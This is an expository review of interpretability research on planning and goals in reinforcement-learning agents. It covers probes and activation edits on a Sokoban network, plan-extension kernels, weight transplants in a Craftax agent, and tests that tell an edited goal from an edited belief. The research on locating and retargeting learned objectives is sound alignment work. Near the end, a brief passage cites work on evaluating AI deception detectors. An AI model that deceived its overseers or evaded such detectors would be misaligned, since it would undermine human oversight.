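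In the talk *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Garriga-Alonso (2023) gave a further reason for choosing Sokoban. In 2019, DeepMind had trained networks that solved more Sokoban levels when given extra time before their first move, which suggested that they were improving a plan. Garriga-Alonso hoped to find candidate plans inside such a network, each with a score for how well it served the network's objective. Goals seemed harder to find in language models.

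DeepMind's Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC) has three convolutional layers, each with 32 channels and its own memory. For every move, the network runs all three layers three times, updating the memory on each pass. The positions in a channel match the squares of the level one to one, apart from a small shift, so an experimenter can edit what the network stores about a single square. The DRC is model-free, meaning it has no built-in simulator of the game and isn't trained to predict what an action will do. If it plans, it learned to do so because planning helped it earn reward.

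### Reading the plan square by square

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set out to show that a DRC agent plans, meaning that it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and uses them to guide what it does. They guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, so they trained probes to predict two facts about each square: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, and the direction of the agent's next step onto it. Either label can also be "never". They took the correct labels from what the agent went on to do.

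They measured the probes by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if a probe finds most of the true cases and is usually right when it reports one. Using only the 32 activations at a square in the middle layer, the box probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions. A probe given the raw contents of the square and its eight neighbours scored only about 0.4. The memory therefore holds information about future pushes that a simple probe cannot get from the square's surroundings.

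When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually joined up into paths from boxes to targets. Over the first few passes, these paths grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a corridor, where it would have blocked the way to another box. Over the next few passes, the plan changed to a longer route that left the corridor open.

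The researchers also changed levels while the agent was playing. In their examples, when they added a wall across a planned route, the agent formed another route. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed only sometimes. They suspect that the network treats some routes as finished and stops working on them. These selected examples suggest that the agent evaluates its plans, but they do not measure how reliably it does so.

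### What extra time does to the plan

If the network searches for a route, extra passes should improve the route it finds. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps at the start of each of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra passes. The plan they decoded with probes became steadily more accurate.

In a set of purpose-built levels, this improvement depended on distance. The agent starts near a box that it could push straight onto a target, but doing so would seal off a corridor with another box and target at its far end. The agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three extra steps to do as well when it was 14 squares long. This is consistent with the agent planning a path backward from the far end of the corridor, a few squares at a time, and avoiding the mistake only once the path reaches the entrance.

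Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a DRC that they had trained for longer, on two billion steps. Giving the agent six extra steps of computation raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels from 76.6% to 81.3%. It solved 6.9% of levels that it had failed without the extra steps, but failed 2.2% that it had solved without them. In the newly solved levels, the agent had been pushing its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

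This agent also tends to walk in a small circle before it touches a box, although every step carries a penalty of 0.1 in reward. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that training encouraged this behavior because it gives the network time to plan. When they held the agent still for six steps, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. They also trained new networks with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. These agents stood still more often, but the total number of steps they spent circling or standing still was about the same. The plan also improved faster during circles than at comparable moments outside them.

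### Rerouting the agent

To test whether the agent uses the plan that the probes read, Bush and colleagues wrote to it. A probe computes its score for an answer $k$, such as "left" or "never", by multiplying the activations at a square by a vector $w_k$. To make the network represent that answer at square $(x,y)$, the experimenter adds the vector to the activations there:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

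The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. In some levels these were routes for the agent to reach a region with boxes, and in others they were routes for a box. They made 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. At every step, they added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent had taken the first step along it. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they added random vectors of similar size.

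| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reroute the agent | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Same, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Reroute a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Same, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well at rerouting the agent, although results varied greatly between sets. Perhaps a strong enough disturbance on the short route sometimes makes the agent avoid that route. The clearest evidence that a vector's content matters therefore comes from the box edit in the third layer, where random vectors almost never worked.

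The researchers wrote only one arrow on the long route, but when they read the plan a few moves later, the network had usually extended it along the whole route. The edits worked less well without the "never" vectors, particularly for the agent's own path. Multiplying the vectors by a large factor also reduced success, which the researchers attribute to off-distribution activations.

In another test, an edit improved the agent's play. Bush and colleagues took 200 corridor levels that the agent always failed without extra time, and added a vector meaning "the agent will step here" at the corridor entrance. This imitates a planned path that has already grown back from the far end. At suitable layers and strengths, the edit led the agent to move the first box out of the way and solve levels it had failed. Damage to the network is very unlikely to have this effect, so the result is good evidence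 that the agent uses the stored plan to choose its moves.

Taufeeque and colleagues doubted that success on hand-built levels would carry over to difficult ones, and tried a more careful edit on the hardest standard set. If $p$ is the probe's vector for a direction and $h$ the activations at a square, they made the smallest change that raises the probe's score to a chosen value $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h)$$

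They also set the scores for the other directions to zero. Editing the direction of a box push changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases, while editing the agent's own direction did so in only 7.1%. Many of the failed box edits would have trapped a box against a wall. When the researchers counted an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked without an obvious trap, the success rate for box edits rose to 82.5%. The agent seems not to follow edits that would make the level unsolvable, though the researchers point out that they edited only one square, so the rest of the stored plan still contradicted the edit.

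In most cases the agent also returned to a better plan as soon as the editing stopped. In a nearly empty level, for example, edits forced the box's route into a detour for four steps. On the fifth step the unedited network computed a short route from the box's new position to the same target. If the edits had changed the agent's goal, the new route should have led somewhere else.

Finding plans has proved easier to automate than editing them. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it plans, without showing them the results of Bush and colleagues. The teams recovered 75.8% of 11 findings on average. They did best on probing, had more trouble with causal edits, and missed that paths grow from both ends.

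### Channels that hold the plan

A probe combines many channels, and some of them may merely correlate with the plan. In a later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque's group used no probes. They inspected all 96 channels in the network's three layers and found that many can be read directly. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for instance, strong activity at a square means the agent will push a box right from there.

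They classed 59 of the 96 channels as path channels. Of these, 20 track boxes, 10 track the agent, and 29 combine several directions. Some are short-term, covering roughly the next ten moves, and others are long-term, covering moves further ahead. The network needs both kinds when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions at different times. As the first box leaves the square, the second box's move passes from the long-term channel to the short-term one.

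To check the classification, the researchers erased the information that a group of channels carried over from earlier steps, while letting those channels recompute whatever they could from the current picture. This cut the solve rate by 57.6% for the 59 path channels and by 10.5% for the other 37. To account for the difference in group size, the researchers also tested 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the solve rate fell by 41.3%. Most of the memory that matters for solving levels is therefore in the path channels.

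They then edited each group of channels to change the action the agent was about to take. The probe results come from the earlier study and use its more generous count.

| What the researchers edited | Edits that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels covering the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
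| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box probe | 82.5% |
| Agent probe | 20.7% |

The agent-movement channels score low partly because they affect the action only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the researchers did not filter for those moments. The channels just before the output score highest, but they hold only the next move. Overwriting them controls the agent almost perfectly for one step without changing the plan or the goal.

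### How the network builds a route

Because individual channels represent the plan, the researchers could read part of the planning method from the weights between them. Kernels, the sets of weights that act as a layer's sliding detectors, first create short stretches of path next to boxes and targets. Other kernels extend these stretches by one square at a time. For pushes to the right along a row of squares, a simplified version of the update would be

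$$a'_x \approx w\,a_{x-1} + u\,a_{x+1} + s_x$$

where $a_x$ is the path activity at square $x$, $w$ carries it forward from a box, $u$ carries it backward from a target, and $s_x$ is the signal from the level itself. That signal is positive next to boxes and targets, and negative at obstacles. Weaker kernels pass activity from one direction's channels to another's, so a path turns mainly when it cannot continue straight.

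The same kernels let the network abandon a bad route. When a path runs into a wall, the negative value there spreads back along the path, weakening it until another can replace it. To test this, the researchers found moments when a stretch of path had suddenly faded beside a square with a negative value, and made that value positive. The path then did not fade in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, but in only 48.9% in the short-term channels, where negative values also have other uses.

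If two routes for a box remain, the channels for different directions at the same square suppress each other until only the strongest stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, a slight difference in activity settled the choice within two steps. When the researchers deleted the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

This account also explains why the network, which was trained on small boards, fails on much larger ones, where a path fades before it reaches the other end. If each extension multiplied the activity by 0.9, only about 12% would be left after 20 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would turn 0.9 into 1.08, and the path would no longer fade. The researchers applied this kind of fix without retraining, by scaling up the kernels that update the memory. They also had to replace the network's final layers, which accept only one board size,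 with a small action probe.

With a factor of 1.2, the network solved winding levels of up to 25×25 squares, compared with 15×15 before, and a 40×40 level it had previously failed. The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40×40 level as 1.4, but its appendix reports success with 1.2 and shows the plan stuck in a loop with 1.4. Too large a factor seems to make it hard for the network to drop bad routes. The result strongly supports the mechanism, and the edit makes the agent better at the task it already had.

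The researchers found similar path channels and extension kernels in four more networks that they trained from different random starting points. They did not explain everything the network does, such as how it decides when to switch from one box to another.

### Whether this is search

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each of the network's plans and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. The later paper describes a square-by-square comparison in which stretches of path grow, fade and suppress one another. This is probably the clearest case yet of a search that a network learned by itself, though it works very differently from a program that lists complete plans and scores them.

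The researchers started the network with two partly built routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing its last two squares. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. So the network normally takes short routes because they connect first, and the path channels contain no measure of total length, even though training penalized the agent for every step. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* treats this preference for routes that connect first as a learned value function that differs slightly from the reward. It therefore calls the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues an objective through its own internal reasoning.

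Researchers have found a shorter-range look-ahead in the chess network Leela Chess Zero. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that the network's choice of move depends unusually strongly on activations at the square where the third move of a winning line lands, and *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends this finding to the seventh move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined puzzles in which the middle layers found the winning move but the final output was a different move. Look-ahead was working normally, but late layers favoured safer moves, and steering against that preference recovered the solution in 71.7% of these puzzles.

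### The marks on the targets

Wentworth's proposal assumes a search that can be given new targets. The Sokoban network's search plans towards targets wherever the level puts them, so its memory must mark where they are. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* lists eight "entity" channels that respond mainly to targets, though some also respond to boxes or the agent. Removing one of these, channel 10 in the middle layer, changed the outcome in 18 of 20 levels. Another channel, number 17 in the last layer, marks target squares with an F1 of 0.98 in the earlier study. The later study nevertheless classes it as a path channel because it also carries some information about where boxes will go.

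Taufeeque and colleagues have come closest to editing the end of the plan. They used a probe for the "next target", the target on which the agent will next place a box, but the probe was mediocre, with an F1 of 0.54. Editing along its direction changed the agent's action as intended in 4.6% of cases, or 13.2% by a more generous count. Even if every edit had worked, the edits would have changed only the order in which the agent used real targets, much as the Heist edits changed which object the agent collected first.

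None of these studies reports erasing the mark on a real target and writing one on an empty square. The experiment would resemble moving the artificial cheese in the maze, and it might run into the same problem, because several channels mark the targets. The picture of the level also enters every layer on every pass, so the real targets would keep reappearing in the memory. The edit would be a convincing success if the agent pushed a box onto the empty square and left it there, even though the real target was still visible and vacant.

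Such an agent would still put boxes on whatever its network registered as a target. To make it do something else with them, such as line them up along a wall, an experimenter would have to change what makes it push boxes to targets. In this network, that seems to be the kernels that start a backward path wherever a target appears. Those kernels are weights, so editing the memory can't change them.

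## When the goal lies in the weights and not in the activations

Thomas Bush, first author on the study that probed Sokoban agents for plans, considered retargeting infeasible in that game. In *Searching for Goals* (2025), Bush tried it on an agent that plays the survival game Craftax, which offers many more things to pursue. Editing the agent's activations did not change what it pursued, but copying new values into between 500 and 50,000 of its about 5 million weights did.

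### An agent with many possible goals

Craftax is a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The agent gathers materials, makes tools, fights monsters and tries to stay alive, and it earns rewards for completing increasingly complex achievements. Many of these depend on others. For instance, the agent needs wood to build a crafting table, and it needs the table to make a pickaxe. Bush thought such a game might encourage an agent to learn the kind of general reasoning that Wentworth proposes to redirect, because the same navigation, combat and survival skills serve many different goals.

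The policy is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Its input is a buffer of past observations, which describe the game in symbols rather than images. Bush trained it with PPO for a billion steps.

### Probes that did no better than the observation

If the agent keeps track of its current goal, that goal should be detectable in its activations. Bush trained linear probes on the activations to predict the next achievement the agent would complete, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft, and the next square in view it would interact with. These probes were accurate, but probes trained on the raw observation alone were about as accurate.

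This baseline matters because a probe can correctly predict the agent's next item even if the agent has no stored goal and merely reacts to what it sees. For example, any competent player standing beside a crafting table with wood and no pickaxe will probably make a wooden pickaxe next, and a probe can learn that pattern. In Sokoban, by contrast, probes on the agent's memory did far better than probes on the nearby squares.

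Bush also tried to steer the agent towards other goals by adding the vectors the probes had learned to its activations, but the agent did not pursue those goals. Bush concluded that the activations contain no information about goals beyond what is in the observation, and that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals.

Equal accuracy does not quite establish this. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that two probes can score the same while getting different cases right. Imagine that the inventory determines the next item in 80 situations out of 100, and that in the other 20 it depends on what the agent is after. A probe on the observation might get those 80 right. If the activations recorded the agent's target but had lost some details of the inventory, a probe on them might also get 80 right, including the 20 that the first probe missed.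 Hewitt and colleagues therefore give the probe both sources and measure the gain over the baseline alone:

$$\text{Perf}([B;\phi]) - \text{Perf}([B;0])$$

Here $B$ is the baseline (the observation, in this case), $\phi$ is the activations, and the zero is a placeholder. When Hewitt and colleagues applied this test to language models, they found that some grammatical information lasted into much deeper layers than the usual comparison had suggested. The same test on the Craftax agent would show whether its activations add anything to the observation. The failed steering supports Bush's conclusion only weakly, because the agent might store its goals in a form that linear probes miss.

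*High-level interpretability* (Colognese, 2023) used other controls, comparing three networks with the same design as the maze agent. One was trained with the cheese anywhere in a 15×15 region and reliably went to it, one was trained with the cheese always in the corner and ignored it elsewhere, and one had random weights. In the middle and later layers, probes located the cheese most accurately in the cheese-seeking network. That network seemed to track a red gem, which was useless to it, only about as well as the random network did.

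All three networks receive the same pictures, so a difference in scores must come from training. However, the method cannot distinguish a mouse that seeks cheese from one that avoids it, since both need the cheese's location. It also failed to identify the corner as the corner-seeking mouse's goal, because probes could read the corner's position from every network.

A commenter on *High-level interpretability* corrected its claim that probes measure how much information activations contain about an object. A network computes its activations from its input, so they can never contain more information than the input does, though they can make that information easier for a probe to extract. The Craftax agent's activations depend on past observations too, so they could contain facts that the current observation lacks, such as where the agent last saw coal. A probe on these activations could therefore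 beat the baseline even if they don't contain a goal.

### Copying a few weights

An agent's weights could make it pursue some goals over others without any activation that represents the current goal. For example, they might make it more likely to attack whenever a cow is near. Bush's second approach was to look for such weights, using a method adapted from work on language models. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a new task), then copied about 0.01% of its weights back into the original model, which recovered more than 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance.

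Bush began by fine-tuning the Craftax agent for 50 million steps on a new reward, for example one that it received only for killing cows. A heavy penalty discouraged changes to the weights. In simplified form, training maximised

$$J_{\text{new}}(\theta) - \lambda \sum_i \lvert \theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{base}} \rvert$$

where $J_{\text{new}}$ is the expected new reward, $\theta_i^{\text{base}}$ is a weight's original value and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Under such a penalty, a weight tends to stay where it is unless moving it earns enough extra reward.

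Bush then ranked the weights by how far they had moved and copied only the top $k$ into the original agent:

$$\theta_i^{\text{edited}} = \begin{cases} \theta_i^{\text{new}} & \text{if weight } i \text{ is among the } k \text{ most changed} \\ \theta_i^{\text{base}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Finally, Bush ran the edited agent for 1,000 episodes and measured how much of the new reward it earned.

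Bush repeated this for twelve rewards. Four were for hunting cows, snails, zombies or skeletons, four for gathering wood, stone, coal or iron, two for making torches or arrows, and two for placing stone on water or lava. Some of these tasks need preparation. For instance, the agent needs a stone pickaxe to mine coal, and must bring wood and coal to a crafting table to make a torch.

Copying 500 to 50,000 weights (0.01% to 1% of the network) from the fine-tuned agent into the original was enough for the original to do as well as the fully fine-tuned one. For example, Bush recorded agents with 50,000 copied weights making torches, placing stone on water and killing cows.

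The transplant does retarget the agent, but each new goal in Craftax requires a new reward and another 50 million steps of training. In the maze agent, an experimenter can set a new target square just by writing one number in a new place. A developer who has already done the Craftax training could use the fine-tuned agent itself, so the transplant is mainly useful for what it may show about how the agent works.

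### Overlap between goals

Bush compared the 25,000 weights that changed most under each reward. Two random sets of that size would share about 125 weights. Many of the real sets shared far more. For example, the sets for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons had a large overlap, which makes sense because the two tasks require similar skills.

Bush also fine-tuned the agent five times on each reward, with different random seeds for the environment. A substantial share of the most-changed weights was common to all five runs. By chance, the expected number of weights common to five random sets of 25,000 would be

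$$5{,}000{,}000 \times 0.005^5 \approx 0.00002$$

Bush took this overlap as evidence that at least some of these weights really do correspond to the rewarded task.

Bush also tested copying the weights for two goals into the agent at once, averaging any weight that appeared in both sets. The agent mostly kept its improvement on both goals.

### Reflexes tied to particular goals

Bush concluded that the agent has reflexes for particular goals that can be partly retargeted, but no long-range reasoning that can be. On this view, fine-tuning on coal strengthens reactions that already helped the agent gather coal, much as shard theory describes. Bush knew of no obvious way to use the method for arbitrary goals, because each set of weights corresponds to something the agent had already learned to do. This limitation may matter less for agents built on language models, whose training text covers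 almost anything a developer might want them to pursue.

The results on overlap and combination support the conclusion that the agent has no common slot for its goals. If it kept its current goal in one place, fine-tuning on any new reward should change mostly the same weights, and writing two goals at once should cause a conflict. Instead, the overlap depended on how similar the goals were, and two sets of weights usually worked together. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the penalty favors small changes, and strengthening a few reactions may take a smaller change than rewriting a slot.

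The evidence against long-range reasoning is weaker. Making a torch takes several steps in the right order, but the original agent had already learned those steps, so either a planner or a chain of reflexes could do it. An experimenter could distinguish the two by putting a cow on an island and copying in the weights for cow hunting. An agent that can redirect its reasoning should gather stone and build a bridge, even if every cow was within reach during fine-tuning, while an agent with stronger cow-hunting reflexes would probably stay on the shore.

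### A located goal or a compressed update

A few thousand weights are enough to change the agent's behaviour, but they may only be a compact record of what fine-tuning did. Their effect on behaviour does not show that they contain a goal.

Part of the sparsity comes from the penalty, which pushes training to change few weights. Panigrahi and colleagues found that in models fine-tuned with AdamW, a standard training algorithm, no small set of weights worked well by itself. Such sets appeared when they added a penalty like Bush's. They also tried ranking weights by how far each had moved, but judged the result "neither concise nor closely connected to the task", so they used training to choose the weights instead. Bush's simpler ranking probably worked because the penalty had already concentrated the changes in a few weights.

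A useful control would be to copy the same number of weights chosen at random, which Bush did not report doing. *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) shows why this matters. It introduced a method called DARE, which discards a random fraction $p$ of the changes that fine-tuning made to a language model and multiplies the rest by

$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

The model could perform about as well with 90% or even 99% of the changes removed. Copying 50,000 of 5 million weights also discards 99% of the changes, so a random selection of that size might do well too. A random selection of 500 weights would probably do worse, since *DARE the Extreme* (2024) found that the method performs poorly when it discards too much or when the changes are large. A fair control for Craftax would choose at random among the weights that changed appreciably, because a penalty may leave most of the others almost the same.

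An even smaller update can have a large effect without being located anywhere in particular. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used reinforcement learning to train just 13 numbers, which brought a language model with 8 billion parameters to 91% on a set of mathematics problems. Their method, TinyLoRA, does not change 13 of the model's own weights. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives the change to a weight matrix as

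$$\Delta W = U\Sigma\Big(\sum_i v_i P_i\Big)V^{T}$$

where $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the original weights, each $P_i$ is a fixed random matrix, and training sets only the numbers $v_i$. Each trained number therefore scales a pattern spread over the whole matrix.

The model could probably already do most of the mathematics and needed only a small change to do it reliably, since those 13 numbers can hardly contain the whole ability. The Craftax agent, similarly, could already find and kill cows. The number of weights an edit needs may be better evidence of how close the new behaviour is to the old one than of where the agent stores its goals.

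The overlap between seeds also has a rival explanation. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning changed only about 5% to 30% of a language model's weights. Two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. Even when the seed, data and training algorithm all differed, 59% of the weights that one run changed had also changed in the other, compared with 23% expected by chance.

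In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute such overlap mainly to the starting model. They compared five runs that began from the same model but used different data and algorithms, and found that training consistently changed the same bands of the weight matrices. When they rotated the weights in a way that left the model's outputs unchanged, the overlap disappeared. The location of the changes therefore depended on how the model's weights were arranged, and very little on what it was learning.

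These language models are much larger than the Craftax agent, and Zhu and colleagues found that rounding in stored weights made the changes look sparser than they were. The same tendency may or may not exist in a small game-playing network. Because it might, the overlap between Bush's five seeds, which share a reward, needs to exceed the overlap between runs on unrelated rewards, measured in the same way, rather than just exceed chance. The large overlap between zombies and skeletons suggests that the reward has some influence on which weights change, beyond any tendency of the network to change the same weights whatever the reward.

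A similar doubt applies to the successful combination of two goals. Panigrahi and colleagues found that a language model trained on several tasks together used mostly separate weights for each, with more overlap between similar tasks. Copying the weights for some tasks worked only for those tasks and related ones. This lends some support to Bush's reading, but two small changes to mostly different weights may coexist simply because they rarely interfere, whether they encode goals, skills or reflexes.

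Bush measured only how much of the new reward the agent earned. An agent that kills more cows may have become more inclined to hunt them or better at hunting. Counting how often it passes up its usual achievements to chase a cow would help distinguish these two possibilities.

### An attempt to subtract an objective

If fine-tuning mainly changed an agent's objective, then reversing the change should reverse the objective. *Trying to isolate objectives* (2023) describes a test of this idea. The experimenter trained a small agent on a reward $R_A$ for long enough that it should have learned how its environment worked, then trained it further on a different reward $R_B$. Since the agent already understood the environment, the second round of training might mostly have changed what it was trying to achieve. The experimenter subtracted that change from the first agent's weights:

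$$\theta^{*} = \theta_A - (\theta_B - \theta_A)$$

The resulting agent should have tried to minimise $R_B$. The subtraction was also likely to damage the agent's skills, which would hide any such tendency, so the experimenter briefly retrained it on $R_A$. The retrained agent showed no tendency to avoid $R_B$.

The experimenter blamed several assumptions. The test requires an agent that works out its actions each time from its objective and its knowledge of the world. If training builds the actions into the weights, the second round changes them as well as the objective. It may also refine the agent's model of its environment or introduce new ways of reasoning, and the subtraction reverses all these changes together. The two rewards may also have been too similar.

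Another mistaken assumption was that the effect of a change reverses when its sign does. For a small change $\Delta$, this is roughly true:

$$J_B(\theta_A \pm \Delta) \approx J_B(\theta_A) \pm g \cdot \Delta$$

where $J_B$ is the expected reward under $R_B$ and $g$ is its gradient, the direction in which it increases fastest. A whole round of training can move the weights much too far for this approximation to hold. Bush's penalty keeps the change smaller and limits unrelated changes, so subtraction might work better on the Craftax agent. If subtracting the cow-hunting weights produced a competent agent that left cows alone, that would be better evidence of a preference than another agent that kills more of them.

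The experimenter proposed training copies of the agent on many different rewards and averaging the weight changes, hoping that the unrelated changes would cancel out. This might find weights that change whenever the objective does. It would not help if each goal has its own weights, as in Bush's account.

The experimenter's larger regret was starting without a clear idea of what an objective is. The agent might not store one. It might instead have a pointer to something in its environment, or only a collection of reactions to particular situations. One commenter thought it very likely that most small agents have only such reactions. Another suggested looking for objectives in tasks that require search and allow the objective to vary, such as chess with changing rules.

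### Agents whose goal changes during training

*Looking for Goal Representations in an RL Agent* describes a small project in which an agent moves around a 4×4 grid containing a blue key, a purple key, a key of another colour and a moving obstacle. The experimenter trained the agent in phases, alternating between a reward that favoured the blue key and one that favoured the purple key. Learning either task from scratch took longer than one phase, but after an initial period of learning, the agent usually earned at least 90% of the maximum reward by the end of each phase. The experimenter inferred that it kept some skills from one phase to the next.

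The observation doesn't show which key is currently worth more, and the network has no memory between moves, so its preference must be in the weights. The plan was to find the part of the network that differed between blue-seeking and purple-seeking versions of the agent, copy it from the first into the second, and ideally edit it so that the agent sought a colour it had never learned to favour. The post reports only the training, not the results of copying or editing. The agent's quick switching is compatible with a separate goal component, but also with weights in which a little training can easily shift the preference either way.

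Developers can also design an agent to take its goal as an input. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a Craftax agent that receives a written goal through a language encoder and earns a reward only for achieving that goal. The agent uses the same weights for every goal, so if it behaves differently under two goals in the same situation, the difference must pass through its activations. An experimenter could look for the activations that carry this signal and test them by replacing them with activations from a run with a different written goal. Bush's original agent did not need such a signal, because it trained under the same set of rewards in every episode.

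## What an edit replaces: a goal, a belief or a route

Editing channel 55 changes where the mouse goes but does not show why it goes there. One of the maze researchers disagreed with the reader who took the channel for a belief, and defended calling it part of a "cheese-seeking motivation". The researcher meant the part of the computation that draws the mouse towards some region of the maze. That region moves with the cheese whenever the maze contains any.

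The reader accepted that editing a belief could redirect the mouse, but doubted that the method would work on a cleverer agent. If a developer wanted such an agent to put the red balls in the blue basket, or to pet every cat in its environment, it would be hard to say which false beliefs would make it do so. An agent with complicated plans might also respond to a false belief in many ways. The reader thought that some agents might have another part, worth calling "values", where an edit could produce whole classes of behaviour. The researcher agreed that editing beliefs would not give this kind of control. The main aim of the work was to learn how training shapes motivations, not to retarget a very capable system.

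The two largely agree about what channel 55 does but differ over what to call it. The reader's point about control still matters, though. A false belief about cheese is enough to steer the mouse because the only thing the mouse does with cheese is go to it.

### A planner with a map, a goal and a route

A simple imaginary program makes the distinction clearer. It keeps a map of the maze with the position of every object, a goal such as "reach the cheese", and a route, which it computes from the other two:

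$$\text{route} = \text{plan}(\text{map}, \text{goal})$$

The program senses only the square it is on and the walls around it. It corrects its map when it finds a mistake, and plans again whenever a wall blocks it or its route runs out.

Suppose that the cheese is at square A and a gem is at square B. An experimenter can send the program to B by changing the map so that it shows the cheese there, by changing the goal to "reach the gem", or by replacing the route with a list of moves that ends at B. The program takes the same walk each time. To tell the edits apart, the experimenter has to change the situation:

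| Situation | Map edited | Goal edited | Route edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new wall blocks the corridor, leaving a longer way to B | Takes the longer way to B | Takes the longer way to B | Plans again and goes to the cheese |
| The gem is at C instead of B | Goes to B | Goes to C | Goes to B |
| The program arrives at B | Finds no cheese and looks elsewhere | Stops | Plans again and goes to the cheese |

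The program's behavior on arrival is informative only if the experimenter has stopped editing. If the experimenter rewrote the map at every step, the program would stop at B as though B were its goal. Mini and colleagues apply their edits at every step. Stopping the edits would not help with the mouse, because its network has no memory, so an edited goal would vanish as quickly as an edited belief. The mouse also never learned what to do on the cheese's square, because reaching it ended the training episode.

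The Sokoban agents have a memory. When researchers stopped editing one agent's plan, it computed a new route to the same target, as the imaginary program does when someone replaces only its route.

### Where an objective might be

Colognese, who used probes to compare three maze networks, defines an internal objective as the internal criterion an agent uses to tell actions that lead to its target from actions that don't. The agent may apply this criterion through search, heuristics or both. To choose a path in a new maze, the mouse needs the cheese's current position and something that makes cheese, rather than another object, its target. Colognese expects the position to be the easier of the two to detect. On this definition, channel 55 can hold part of the mouse's objective without holding the part that makes cheese the target.

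Colognese works through two toy models to see what form an objective could take. One is a thermostat that turns on the heating when the temperature $T$ is at or below a target $T^*$, and the air conditioning when it is above. A network with two hidden units can do this:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ T^* - T), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ T - T^*)$$

The target $T^*$ is a constant in both hidden units. Doubling every weight and constant that feeds these units, and halving the weights leading out of them, changes the stored constant to $2T^*$ but does not change the thermostat's behavior. An observer who found that number could not interpret it without knowing how the rest of the network uses it.

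Colognese also notes that one can retarget the thermostat by altering the temperature reading. If an experimenter adds $c$ degrees to the reading, the first hidden unit computes

$$T^* - (T + c) = (T^* - c) - T$$

and the same holds, with the signs reversed, for the second. So a reading that is three degrees too high has exactly the same effect on the rest of the network as a target that is three degrees lower. No test of when the heating comes on could distinguish the false belief from the new goal. If the thermostat also had a display, the two would differ, because the false reading would appear on it and the lower target would not. In general, behaviour can separate a belief from a goal only if the agent uses the belief for something else as well.

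The other toy model is an agent in a maze with a yellow star and a red gem. It simulates the result of every possible plan and chooses the one with the highest value, where the value is

$$V = -\big(\lvert x_{\text{mouse}} - x_{\text{star}} \rvert + \lvert y_{\text{mouse}} - y_{\text{star}} \rvert\big)$$

The gem's coordinates also enter the value function, but with no weight. An experimenter who changed the star's coordinates on their way in would give the agent a false belief. To change the goal, the experimenter could swap the weights on the star's and the gem's coordinates, so that the agent sought the gem while its information about both objects stayed correct. (Colognese describes swapping the mouse's weights with the gem's, but the formula would then measure the distance from the gem to the star, which the mouse cannot change by moving.)

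To identify this agent's target, an observer would have to find the value function inside the network, feed it many possible situations, and see which ones it scores highest, because no single weight or activation stores the target. Colognese thinks the hardest part would be finding the function and recognising what it does.

In some systems, a goal may be only a reliable pattern in what the agent does, with no common internal cause for an experimenter to edit. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives an analogous example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line for another. An opponent can exploit this pattern, but the program need not contain a representation of discovered attacks, because its search may produce each one separately.

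### Tests for a change of goal

These examples suggest five tests for an edit meant to replace an agent's goal. Each test rules out a different rival explanation, so none is decisive alone.

| The edit should | What this would rule out | The maze edits so far |
|---|---|---|
| Make the agent seek a kind of object that never earned reward, wherever it is | A false belief about the old object's position | Untested, since the edits specify only places |
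| Work from any starting point and around new obstacles | A fixed route or a reflex | Partly tested, without detours |
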